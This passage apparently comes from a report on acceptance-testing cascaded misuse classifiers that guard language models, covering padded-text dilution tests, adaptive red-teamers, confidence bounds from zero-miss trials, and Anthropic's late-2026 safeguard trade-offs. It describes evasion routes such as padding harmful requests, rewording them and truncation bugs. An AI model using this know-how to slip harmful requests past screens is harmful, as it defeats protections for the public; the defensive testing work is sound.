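1. Run padded harmful and benign passages through each screen separately, using the dilution test described earlier. For the cheap screen, record the share of harmful texts that it forwards or flags. If the cascade may miss at most 5%, this share has to be at least 95%, however good the expensive screen is.
2. Run the same texts through the whole system, in the form in which users will reach it. Anthropic found during development that infrastructure bugs can work as effective jailbreaks. A screen that never receives the end of a long document would be one example.
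3. Hire adaptive testers. Tell them how the system works, let them see which attempts fail, and give them weeks. Anthropic found that sample questions and the grading criteria made its testers more efficient. It also changed its rewards to favour attacks that answer more of the questions in more detail.
4. Judge an attack by what the attacker gets out of it. If the model ignores a padded request that the screen passed, the tester should still record the miss, because a better model might not ignore it.
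5. Repeat the tests after every change to the screens, their thresholds, the model they protect or its input limit. A probe needs particular care here, since it reads the activations of one model and a new model has different ones.

Retesting also matters after a failure. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls on the models "in over 99% of cases". That is the right thing to measure first, but developers should expect a classifier to do well on the technique it was just trained against, so they also need to rerun the other attacks and the benign texts.

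Some test passages should stay hidden from the developers. Anthropic warns that relying only on synthetic tests can lead to overfitting on a limited set of cases, and recommends regular testing by people as well.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a screen catches all 300 attacks in a test. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of no misses would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%, but no more than that. In general, after *n* independent trials without a failure, the upper limit is

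1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is close to 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

A prompt classifier's true error rate can be above zero even when its published rate is zero. One of the DeepMind probes missed 0.0% of the long attacks, but the test probably included 231 attacks, so the true miss rate could be as high as 1.3%. The attention probe flagged none of 812 long benign inputs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 0.4%, several times what most providers could accept.

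Demanding a perfect score on a small test also rejects good screens. A screen with a true miss rate of 0.5%, twice as good as a 1% requirement, would get through 299 attacks without a miss only about 22% of the time. A larger test can allow a few failures and still support the same conclusion:

| Misses allowed | Attacks needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
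| 5 | 1,049 |

With 1,049 attacks and five misses allowed, the same screen would pass about 57% of the time.

The trials have to be independent, and trials on padded texts often aren't. Suppose a tester makes 300 texts by putting each of 30 harmful passages into ten different fillers. If whether the screen catches a text depends mostly on the passage, the test gives little more information than 30 independent trials, and finding no misses only shows that the miss rate is below about 10%. Using 300 different passages takes more work but supports a much stronger claim.

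Enlarging the sample doesn't help with kinds of attack that it leaves out. The 1% limit applies to attacks drawn in the same way as the test attacks, and an attacker doesn't draw at random. The selected DeepMind probe could do well on a test made entirely of padded requests in plain words, even though it misses 42% of reworded attacks. For the same reason, the hours spent by adaptive testers can't be converted into a miss rate, though they are evidence of how hard the system is to break for people with the testers' skill, time and money.

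### The state of misuse filters in late 2026

Recent statements about deployed misuse filters suggest that Anthropic is still struggling with both kinds of error. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published when Fable 5 launched in June, reported that the company had tuned its safeguards conservatively, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% of queries flagged in the Sonnet 4.5 test, because a session can contain many queries and the Fable safeguards also cover cybersecurity.

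By September, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model's safeguards raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks, and accepted that its classifiers would keep blocking some benign uses. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described a similar margin as temporary while the company works to reduce false alarms.

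Both cards state that Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. A negative result like this depends on who searched and for how long.

In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to everyone and restricted Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model, to organisations that apply for access. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow its general release. A weakness in these screens can now delay a product. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as writing on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

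A miss does more harm when the model behind the screen is more capable, so a miss rate that was acceptable for one model can be too high for the next, even if the classifiers haven't got worse. The required rates in an acceptance test therefore need revising with each new model.

Outsiders may be able to check more of this in future. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Johnson names METR, SecureBio and Accenture among those with "employee-like access" to its models. If that access includes the screens, the evaluators could test each stage of a cascade separately, whereas customers who see only the final verdict can't.
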